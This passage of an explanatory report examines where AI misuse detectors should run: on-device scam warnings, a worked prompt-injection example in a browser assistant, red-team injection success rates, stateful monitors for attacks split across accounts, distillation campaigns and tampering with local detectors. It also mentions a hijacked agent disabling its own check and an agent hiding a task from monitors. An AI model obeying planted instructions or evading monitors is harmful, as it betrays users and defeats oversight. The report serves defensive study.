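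The researchers did not report how the cloud model would have handled the same 80 prompts alone, so it is hard to say whether the tiny model helped or hurt. The user sees the opening words immediately, so the cloud model can change the direction of the response but cannot remove those words. The arrangement also does not keep the question private, because the cloud model receives it too.

The study includes a rare measurement of energy use. The tiny model used 31 millijoules per token, and a model with 135 million parameters used 141. Zhang and colleagues give no battery figures for MobileGrail, which has about 70 times as many parameters as the tiny model.

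### Warnings in phones and browsers

Companies already run detectors on hundreds of phone and computer models, mostly to warn people about scams and unwanted images. These products show how on-device detection works outside the laboratory, though they don't check how people use AI models.

Google's Chrome browser saves power by using its local model sparingly. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how warning signs, such as a page trying to lock the keyboard, cause Chrome to run Gemini Nano, a small language model on the device. The model summarises features of the page, such as its apparent purpose. Chrome sends the summary to Google's Safe Browsing service, which combines it with other information and makes the final decision. Chrome also limits the model's use of the graphics chip so that the check doesn't slow the computer. Like the providers'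 two-stage systems, this design runs the model that needs more computation only on a few suspicious cases, but here that model is on the user's device.

Microsoft's Edge browser uses a local image model to look for full-screen pages that imitate virus alerts or police notices. According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), it is on by default only on computers with more than 2 GB of memory and four processor cores.

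Scam Detection, a feature of Google's phone app, listens for speech patterns typical of fraud and warns the user during the call. It is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to tell the other person that the feature is on. The page warns that the feature will miss some scams but gives no error rates. As of 2026, the feature was available on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Sharma (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, that Google was expanding scam detection worldwide.

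Google Messages can blur pictures that may contain nudity, as Apple's devices do. A shared Android component, SafetyCore, classifies the pictures, but only when an app calls it. Google turns the blurring feature on by default for teenagers and off by default for adults. Google acknowledges that the feature sometimes flags harmless pictures and misses nude ones.

The companies describe what leaves the device as follows.

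| Warning | What the device checks | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| Google's scam-call warning | Speech in calls that may be scams | No audio or transcript |
| Google Messages nudity warning | Images and videos sent or received | No detected images and no results |
| Apple's nudity and violence warning | Photos and videos in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and some other apps | The content, if the user reports someone for sending nudity |
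| Chrome's scam check | Suspicious web pages | A summary, if the user has chosen Enhanced Protection |
| Edge's Scareware blocker | Full-screen web pages | An alert, if the user's settings allow it, or a screenshot, if the user reports the page |

"On-device" often means only that the analysis is local, and the device may still send some data elsewhere. Apple's *Improve Sensitive Content Warning & Privacy* describes an optional programme that collects totals, such as how many images the feature identified as explicit, and uses techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Other systems can collect more revealing data. The Stack's *Google's anti-scam AI will analyse your texts and calls* reports Google's statement that it uses text messages to train its scam detector only if users have flagged them as scams. The content of those flagged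 messages does go to Google's servers.

### What one device can and cannot see

A detector on the device can check content that servers cannot read because of end-to-end encryption. Google (2024) gave this as a reason for checking images on the phone. Phone makers may extend such checks to calls in other companies' apps. *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes code found in a test version of Samsung's software that would analyze these calls on the phone for scams and faked voices. Samsung has not announced the feature.

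A detector on the device can also check the same page the user sees, at the moment the user sees it. Bawa and colleagues found that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so it may be gone before Google's crawlers reach it. Some sites also show crawlers a different page from the one they show a potential victim. In Microsoft's trials, the local model protected people from new scams hours or days before the sites appeared on global blocklists. A local detector can also work without an internet connection, which matters most when the AI model runs offline and no server can check it.

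A detector on a user's device monitors only that user, so it can help protect other people only if the device shares some information. In one case Microsoft describes, a scam impersonating the police had reached 30 percent of its targets before the first user reported it. Edge's local model could recognise the page on each computer where it was running, but it could not warn anyone else. Users' reports to a central service did protect others, and during the trial each report protected about 50 people. After Microsoft sped up the process, central blocking began when the same scam, on a new site, had reached 5 percent of its targets. Microsoft has since added a setting that sends an alert automatically, without a screenshot.

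Local detectors also go out of date. A provider can update a detector on its servers for everyone at once, but each phone has to download a new version of a local detector, and older phones may not be able to run it. Pixel phones older than the Pixel 9 use models smaller than Gemini Nano to detect scam calls, and these did worse in tests described in Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. How well people are protected therefore depends partly on how recent a phone they can afford.

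All of these products assume that the user wants the warning. In *Client-side AI to combat online toxicity*, Nalpas (2024) describes a case where the user may not want it, a website that checks comments for abuse in the browser as people type. Its model gives the sentence "I hate your garden, and I will kill your plants" a threat score of 0.82, and the site can suggest a rewrite before the comment leaves the device. But a user with some technical skill can disable the check, so Nalpas advises websites to also check comments on the server.

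## Where should prompt injection be detected?

Users want an on-device check for prompt injection to work, because they stand to lose money or files in an attack. This removes the main objection to checking for misuse on a user's own device, which is that the user can switch the check off.

### How far the incentive argument goes

The argument is simplest when one person owns the device, uses it and would suffer from the attack. On a family tablet, a child may use the assistant while a parent's email account is open. At work, an employee's agent may leak customer records, and the customers bear most of the loss. Neither the child nor the employee wants the attack to succeed, but they have less reason to tolerate interruptions. A parent or an employer can lock the setting to address this.

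User carelessness is probably a bigger problem than divided ownership. MobileGrail, the phone detector described earlier, interrupted nearly one in six harmless tasks in its tests. A careless user may well switch off a detector like that after a few false alarms, so it may not be running when an attack arrives.

Malware with enough control over a computer can disable any check running on it, but its author can already read the files and steal the passwords, so they have little need to trick an AI system into doing it. The agent itself is a harder case because, if it can run commands and change its own settings, one successful injection could switch off the check meant to stop the next.

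The check therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog essay, illustrates this with a test feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The software labels some messages as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. The labels are part of the text the model reads, and the essay reports finding nothing that enforces them, so a hijacked model could ignore them.

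### A recipe page, step by step

Suppose a user asks a browser assistant to add the ingredients from a soup recipe on a web page to a shopping list. The assistant's model runs on a provider's servers. Below the recipe, the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to sign the reader up for the site's newsletter.

At the start, the browser software and the provider both receive the user's request. The browser can also detect that the words came from the keyboard.

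When the assistant reads the page, the browser has the page's address and can determine whether the newsletter sentence is visible on the screen, and whether it belongs to the recipe, a reader's comment or an advertisement from another site. The provider receives the request and the page in one prompt, and knows only what the browser included about where each part came from. However, the provider has access to the model's activations, which the browser lacks.

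Next, the model adds the ingredients to the list and proposes to type the user's email address into a form and press "Subscribe". The provider knows about the proposal because its model wrote it. The browser has more information about what the action would affect, such as whether the form contains hidden fields and which company would receive it. That information matters more when the button is labeled only "Continue".

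Finally, the browser either carries out the command to press the button or blocks it. The provider can withhold a command, but once it has sent one, only software on the device can stop it.

In this example, a check at the provider reduces the user's privacy only slightly, since the provider needs the page anyway to run the model.

### Checking the text, the action, or with the user

A scanner for incoming text would look for the newsletter sentence before the model acts on it. A check on actions would compare "subscribe to a newsletter" with "make a shopping list" and detect that the user never requested the subscription. The software could also require the user's confirmation before it submits the form.

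The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, described earlier, is strong evidence for checking the agent's actions, because monitors that judged the content the agent received detected injections no better than chance.

The design of the test probably explains much of that failure. The harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, but the agent ignored them and finished the user's task. A monitor that reads only the incoming text therefore has almost no way to tell the two groups apart. This makes the result a little unfair to scanners, which are meant to catch planted text whether or not the agent obeys it.

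Prompt injection leaves little time for detection, which is another reason to check actions, and to check them beforehand. In the injected transcripts, the harm window, in which a flag counts as timely, had a median length of 2 messages, compared with 10 when a user split up a harmful job. The check therefore has to run after the agent proposes an action and before it happens. If the agent is working on someone's laptop, the check has to run on the laptop or in the path of every command sent to it.

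A stricter method is to decide in advance what the agent may do. In the soup example, the software could grant permission only to read the page and write to the shopping list. *Where the check lives* cites a test of CapScope, a system from Peking University that issues such permissions outside the text the model reads. Of 75 injected attacks, 46 got past a conventional list of forbidden actions, but only 3 got past the permissions. With CapScope, the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145. Broad requests are also harder to translate into permissions than a request for a shopping list.

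Asking the user provides information that no detector has, such as whether they actually want the newsletter. But people who see many such questions tend to approve them without reading. The question must also describe the real action, so the software should generate it from the form rather than let a possibly hijacked model write it. And some attacks never trigger a question. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

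### Where current products run these checks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and a separate classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode and has made it the default in Claude Code, so software now makes many decisions that could otherwise go to the user as permission requests. If the probes read activations, as Anthropic's weapons detectors do, they must run on the servers with the model.

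OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, show that an agent can run without the user's own device. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. slabb (2026) notes in *Always-on agents arrived this week. Here's the gate for what they read* that this computer is in the cloud. Users can set Custom Rules for what a dot may do, and OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts.

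The user of a dot wants that check to work as much as a laptop owner would. But the dot reads web pages on a machine the user doesn't control, so a detector on the user's phone couldn't inspect them. The user can still approve sensitive actions on the phone, though an agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

Some protections limit what an agent can do without trying to recognise an attack. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode, which *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes as a feature for the small set of users who might need it. For persistent agents within the company, OpenAI combines automatic review with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach.

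### How often injections succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with British and American government institutes and model developers on a benchmark of 37 scenarios. It contains 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports that the chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1 percent with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from 0.4 to 4.8 percent. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. The Claude models were tested without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

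Newer models have not reversed the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Cross cites OpenAI's own October figure of 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection, which arrives through outside content. That figure comes from a different test, so it does not show how Sol would rank against Claude.

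Testing against a fixed set of known attacks also makes a model look more robust than it is, because real attackers change their methods. Anthropic therefore reports tests with more persistent attackers. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without and with injection safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
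| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three rows were the probes alone, while browsing also used the action classifier. In coding, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts, but the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. The browsing test is milder because testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new one.

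Screen-based agents have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. According to a February 2026 system card reported by VentureBeat, attacks on an earlier Claude model succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1 percent. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14 percent. Still, according to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

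The coding results also show that the two kinds of monitoring can conflict. Anthropic's detector for cyber misuse sent about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that older model, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the user may be dangerous, but here it made an innocent user's agent easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

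### What the provider can add

An attacker can send the same prompt injection to many assistants without choosing a particular victim. Anthropic gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 5 of about 7,100 runs (0.07 percent) with Fable 5.1. At that rate, an attacker who reached a million assistants would hijack about 700. The successes would probably cluster, since a text that works on one assistant is likely to work on others running the same model.

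A detector on one laptop encounters a single strange email. The provider may receive the same strange sentence from thousands of unrelated customers within an hour. Repetition alone proves little, because ordinary newsletters repeat as well, but repetition of a passage that a detector already finds suspicious is strong evidence. The provider can then block the passage for everyone at once, including people whose own devices would have missed it. (Linking the accounts behind an attack is a separate problem.)

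The provider is also more likely to notice an attacker's preparations. Anyone can buy a product with a local detector and test attacks on it in private, whereas repeated attempts against a server leave traces. Anthropic says that many attempts increase a real attacker's risk of detection, but this is true only if somebody can observe the attempts.

A local check could give the provider much of this knowledge without sending it the user's content. When the detector flags a passage, the device could compute a fingerprint, a short code that is always the same for the same text. It would send the provider only the fingerprint, the type of attack and its severity. Once enough devices had reported the same fingerprint, the provider could send it to all the other devices, which would block any matching passage.

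OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, a partly similar system for business customers. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share the content. That is enough to count attacks, but without a fingerprint the provider can't tell whether two customers received the same attack.

An exact fingerprint no longer matches after a small change to the text, and a looser one reveals more about what the user was reading. Even an exact fingerprint can reveal a passage if the provider guesses the text correctly. An attacker could also send false reports to get a legitimate website blocked, so the provider would need to confirm them. It can fetch a public page itself, but it would have to ask the recipient of a private email for the suspicious passage. Many people would probably agree to share it because the attacker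 wrote it, but the device should show them the passage first in case it contains their name or other personal details.

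## Which attacks show only across conversations and accounts?

When misuse is spread over many conversations, each request can be one that an innocent customer might send. The requests may also lack the repeated text that lets a provider recognise a mass-mailed prompt injection. Detecting this kind of misuse requires stateful monitoring, which stores earlier requests and analyses them together. It also requires linkability, the degree to which an observer can tell that separate requests or accounts belong to the same actor.

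### Retries and divided projects

The simplest attack of this kind is to retry a request until it succeeds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87 percent. A detector that checks each request alone treats the 200th attempt like the first, but one that keeps a record can flag the repetition, since few innocent users make the same forbidden request 200 times.

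A divided project is harder to recognise because its parts differ from one another. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The company says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a login worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

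At its busiest, the campaign made several requests a second. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as they found them. Some of the intrusions had succeeded before anyone put together the evidence already in Anthropic's records.

Other attacks leave much less evidence to combine. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Even together, these questions are weak evidence, since a sport shooter might ask all three.

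In some cases the harm lies outside the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of more than 20 dating apps. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas posing as people, and users paid to keep messaging them. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, so someone reading a single chat could not have recognised the fraud without knowing about the app and its charges.

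### Stolen keys and false accounts

Developers' software identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a secret code that also determines who pays. A thief who copies a key gets free computing, and the provider's records attribute the thief's requests to the key's owner. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

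Stolen keys make per-account records misleading. The thief's requests are mixed with the owner's, which may be numerous and harmless, and a thief with several keys leaves traces in several owners' records. Banning an account stops the thief but also cuts off the victim.

The largest documented campaigns involve distillation without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

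By September Anthropic had found a bigger campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. The campaign made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic says Alibaba was collecting Claude's written reasoning to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

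According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. They had written ordinary requests for their own purposes, so a detector that read only those requests would have had little to find.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation attacks. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the extraction goes back to 2024. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the campaigns targeted Claude,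 GPT, Gemini and Grok, so the evidence is spread across at least four American companies. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Distillation directly harms the provider, which has a commercial reason to stop it. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copied model gains abilities without the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects.

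### How a stateful monitor works

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive and links them by content (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). Providers can combine that method with account and payment records, in roughly these five steps.

1. Summarise. An ordinary detector first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then reduces the request to something it can compare quickly, either a short description or an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Human investigations use summaries as well. Anthropic produced one for each of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year.
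2. Link. The provider looks for signs that requests have a common source, such as the same account, payment card, network address or unusual wording. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account, and traced them to a French advertising agency, because the sites shared their hosting.
3. Cluster. The monitor puts related requests into groups. In Brown and colleagues' system, each group has an average embedding *c*, and a new request with embedding *e* joins the group for which the product *e*·*c* is largest. If even the largest product is below a threshold, the request starts a new group. The monitor therefore compares each request with a list of groups instead of every earlier request, which would be too slow for live traffic.
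4. Score. The monitor adds up the highest suspicion scores in the group and compares the sum with another threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests can then trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.
5. Escalate. A language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. A provider can also send the group to human investigators or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic does the latter when it finds signs of unauthorised resale, for example, and bans accounts that fail the check.

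The compute-intensive model runs only in the last step, so about 99 percent of requests in Brown and colleagues' tests had almost no added delay.

### The arithmetic of weak evidence

Linking matters so much because weak evidence multiplies. Suppose the odds that a given user is malicious are 1 to 100,000, and that each request the user sends is slightly more typical of an attacker than of an innocent person, enough to multiply the odds by 1.22 (*e* to the power 0.2). After *n* requests the odds are

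10⁻⁵ × *e*^(0.2*n*).

A single request barely changes the odds that a user is malicious. After 58 requests the odds are about even, and after 100 they are about 4,850 to 1 in favour of malice. If the attacker splits the same 100 requests evenly among ten accounts that the provider can't link, the odds of malice for each account, based on its ten requests, are about 7 in 100,000.

| How the provider groups the 100 requests | Requests in each group | Odds that a group is malicious |
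|---|---|---|
| All together | 100 | 4,850 to 1 |
| Two groups | 50 | 1 to 4.5 |
| Five groups | 20 | 1 to 1,800 |
| Ten groups | 10 | 1 to 13,500 |

If the provider misses only the link between the two halves of the campaign, it goes from near certainty to having only a reason to investigate. If it sees ten separate accounts, it has no grounds to act, because banning every account with those odds would ban about 13,500 innocent accounts for each guilty one.

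The multiplication is correct only if every request adds new evidence. A teacher preparing a computer security course might send a hundred requests about password theft. These would all look slightly suspicious for the same reason, so the later ones would add very little evidence. If all hundred carry only as much evidence as 20 independent requests, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 against malice. A monitor that multiplied a hundred times would wrongly classify the teacher as almost certainly malicious.

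A sound calculation also has to let ordinary requests lower the estimated odds of an attack. A score that adds up only the most suspicious items ignores ordinary requests, which keeps harmless traffic from hiding an attack. But a customer who sends a million requests will produce more suspicious-looking ones by chance than a customer who sends a hundred, so the threshold needs to rise with the amount of use.

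A monitor that links innocent people by mistake can flag them as a single malicious user. Suppose a hundred students share a university's network address, and each sends one request that multiplies the odds of malice by 1.22. The odds for each student are still about 1 to 82,000, but a monitor that treats them as one user calculates odds of 4,850 to 1 in favor of malice. Grouping by content carries a similar risk because people with the same homework or job send similar requests.

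Resellers make these mistakes more likely. TechInformed reports that Anthropic found a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In such cases, accounts that share a network address probably share a reseller, but the customers behind them may have different purposes.

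### What tests have found

In June 2025, Brown and colleagues published a benchmark that measured how well a detector could identify a harmful user rather than a harmful request. They took dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse and had a model split them into harmless-looking parts. For comparison, they also split similar questions that those models answer freely. They reported results as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

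An ordinary detector, Llama-Guard-3-8B, had an AUC of only 0.60 on the separate parts, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. The researchers then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history of 10 to 400 and had a model judge them together. This improved the trained detector only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was apparently better at working out what the pieces had in common.

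False positives still rose considerably when harmful requests were a small part of a user's traffic. The test also assumed that the provider could trace every request to the right user, but stolen keys and fraudulent accounts often prevent this.

Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor groups requests by content across accounts, so it does not need that assumption. To test it, the researchers had one AI model supervise hacking exercises and divide the work among agents that each knew only a small part of the task. The supervisor, an open-weight model, solved none of the exercises alone but solved 37 to 40 percent when it directed stronger agents. An ordinary monitor caught these divided attacks a fifth as often as earlier kinds.

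The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations, first using ten for each harmful one, then a hundred. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
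| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. That is an advance on 2025, but even the lowest of these false-positive rates means wrongly blocking 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Real traffic also contains many more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack, and the stateful monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

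Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The researchers revised the design in response to the weaknesses this exposed. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different identities. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation, a longer history stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens.

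A monitor needs to keep track of suspicion, and more text alone may not help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and others in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked suspicion as it built up caught it. Pramod and colleagues' own monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided jobs when judging the agent's actions. This is higher than the 0.86 from 2025, but the tests differ, and each of these jobs stayed within one conversation.

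Better models can't fully compensate when a provider can't link an attacker's accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without reliable links between attackers' identities, stateful defences either fail to stop them or block too many innocent users. Providers can make new identities harder to obtain, for instance by asking for a payment card or an identity document. This raises the attacker's costs, but resellers already open accounts with stolen cards and false identities.

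### Who can see which pattern

A detector on one device could count one person's retries. But the campaigns described above sent their requests from the attackers' own software, so a detector on an ordinary user's phone would never have processed them.

A business customer can compare the requests of all its own users. It is also in the best position to notice a stolen key, since it knows which requests its software made and it receives the bill. But it knows nothing about other businesses' users. If someone splits a project into ten parts and sends each through a different company's chatbot, each company receives only one part. Logs that customers hold separately have the same limit unless they are searched together.

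The provider can compare accounts, payments and network addresses across all its customers, so it is the only one of the three that could have found the distillation networks. But many customers reach Claude through a cloud company, and when they use Amazon's or Google's service, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The distillation networks used these platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. The cloud company may notice suspicious activity itself. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

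A provider also needs outsiders' help to learn what happens beyond its service. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic's investigators rely on public reporting and data from other platforms to find out whether anyone reads the propaganda that Claude helped write.

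Some campaigns become clear only when several providers compare what they know. According to Anthropic, researchers at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used another American laboratory's best model to solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The dating network used Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and generate profile pictures.

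Providers do share some of this information. Anthropic gave its findings on the dating network to the other laboratories involved and told Apple and Google about the apps. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on threat and vulnerability sharing in February 2026. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter.

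The American government wants more information sharing. PC Gamer reported that the White House planned to give AI companies information about distillation campaigns and help them coordinate. The September advisory recommends that organisations share intelligence with one another, according to a summary on TheNote.

In its published cases, Anthropic shared its findings after it had identified an attack. Other companies can then search their own records for the same network addresses and web domains, some of which Anthropic also makes public. The two laboratories would have had to compare live account data to catch a campaign like Zhipu's while it was running. Neither the Forum's announcements nor Anthropic's case studies describe a system for this.

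## What happens when the user controls the device or the model?

The owner of a desktop computer can usually change its operating system, but a phone's owner usually can't. How well an on-device safety check resists tampering therefore depends more on who has administrator rights than on who bought the device. In cases of misuse, the person with those rights may be the one the check is meant to stop.

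### Four degrees of control

| | Who can remove the check | Who can alter it | How the user can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked phone | The maker, or the user if the maker provides a switch | The maker | Dismiss the warning or use a different app |
| Managed work laptop | The employer's administrators | The administrators, within limits set by the vendor | Use a personal device |
| Computer whose owner has full rights | The owner | The owner | Dismiss the warning or run other software |
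| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user, if there is a check at all | The user | Never install one |

A device can move between these rows. A parent who sets a passcode on a child's phone has roughly the same role as an employer's administrator. Some makers let owners unlock their phones and install a different operating system. A phone changed in this way protects a detector no better than an ordinary computer does.

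The workaround in the last column requires no technical skill. Even a check that nobody can remove covers only one device, so an employee whose laptop blocks a request can type it into a phone instead.

### What protects a detector on the device

Signed software is the basic protection. The developer signs the detector with a private key, and the device runs it only if the signature matches, so an altered copy won't start. But the operating system does this check, and someone may have altered it too. Secure start-up therefore checks each layer before it runs. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the software that loads the operating system, which verifies the operating system, which verifies the apps. The maker controls the keys for every layer on a locked phone, but an owner with full rights can switch secure start-up off on most personal computers.

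Attestation can make tampering costly even then. It is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, and a server can demand one before it provides a service. The server first sends the device a random number. A security chip combines the number with fingerprints of the software that has started, and signs the result with a key that the owner isn't meant to be able to extract. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions, and only then grants access. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse a statement from before the tampering. (Users can apply the same technique in the other direction, to check a provider's servers.)

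Some banking apps already refuse to run on phones whose owners have replaced the operating system. An AI app could do the same, but attestation can't restrict someone who doesn't need the server, such as a person running a model offline. It also shuts out people who changed their software for harmless reasons, for instance to keep an old phone secure after its maker stopped updating it.

Developers can also encrypt the detector's model file, which hides its contents in storage. But the device has to decrypt the file to use it, so encryption mostly delays a determined owner. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) showed that someone who controls a phone could defeat the image detector that Google Messages uses.

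Frequent updates limit how long any such weakness stays exploitable. An owner with full rights can decline the updates, but a server that requires attestation can reject old versions.

### A detector that the adversary can study

A provider can keep its detector secret, refuse requests without revealing the detector's score, limit the number of attempts, and close accounts that make too many. It loses all of these options against an adversary who has a copy of the detector.

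Users can test attacks much faster on a detector they control. Anthropic's bounty testers needed an estimated 1,736 hours for about 198,000 attempts. Someone with a copy of Reflex-Guard, the small text detector, could make as many in about two hours, with nobody counting them. Anthropic's testers had a harder job, though, because they also had to get useful answers out of the model. An attack that works on one phone will probably work on every phone with the same version.

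Attackers learn something about a server's detector from each refusal, so keeping the detector secret doesn't make it safe. But each attempt takes time, and they may lose an account.

Signed software and secure boot don't stop a prompt injection attacker from practising on another copy of the detector, so quick updates matter more against this kind of attack.

### Local models with rules on a server

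A company can run the model on the user's computer but keep the accounts, rules or signing keys on its own servers. Microsoft Paint works this way on computers with a suitable chip. According to Microsoft's instructions, the chip generates the images locally, but the user has to sign in and stay connected to the internet. Microsoft's cloud service filters the prompts and collects them together with device and user identifiers. Users who repeatedly try to create harmful images can be suspended, permanently in severe cases. Microsoft thus gets a record of each account's behaviour, as the provider of a hosted model would.

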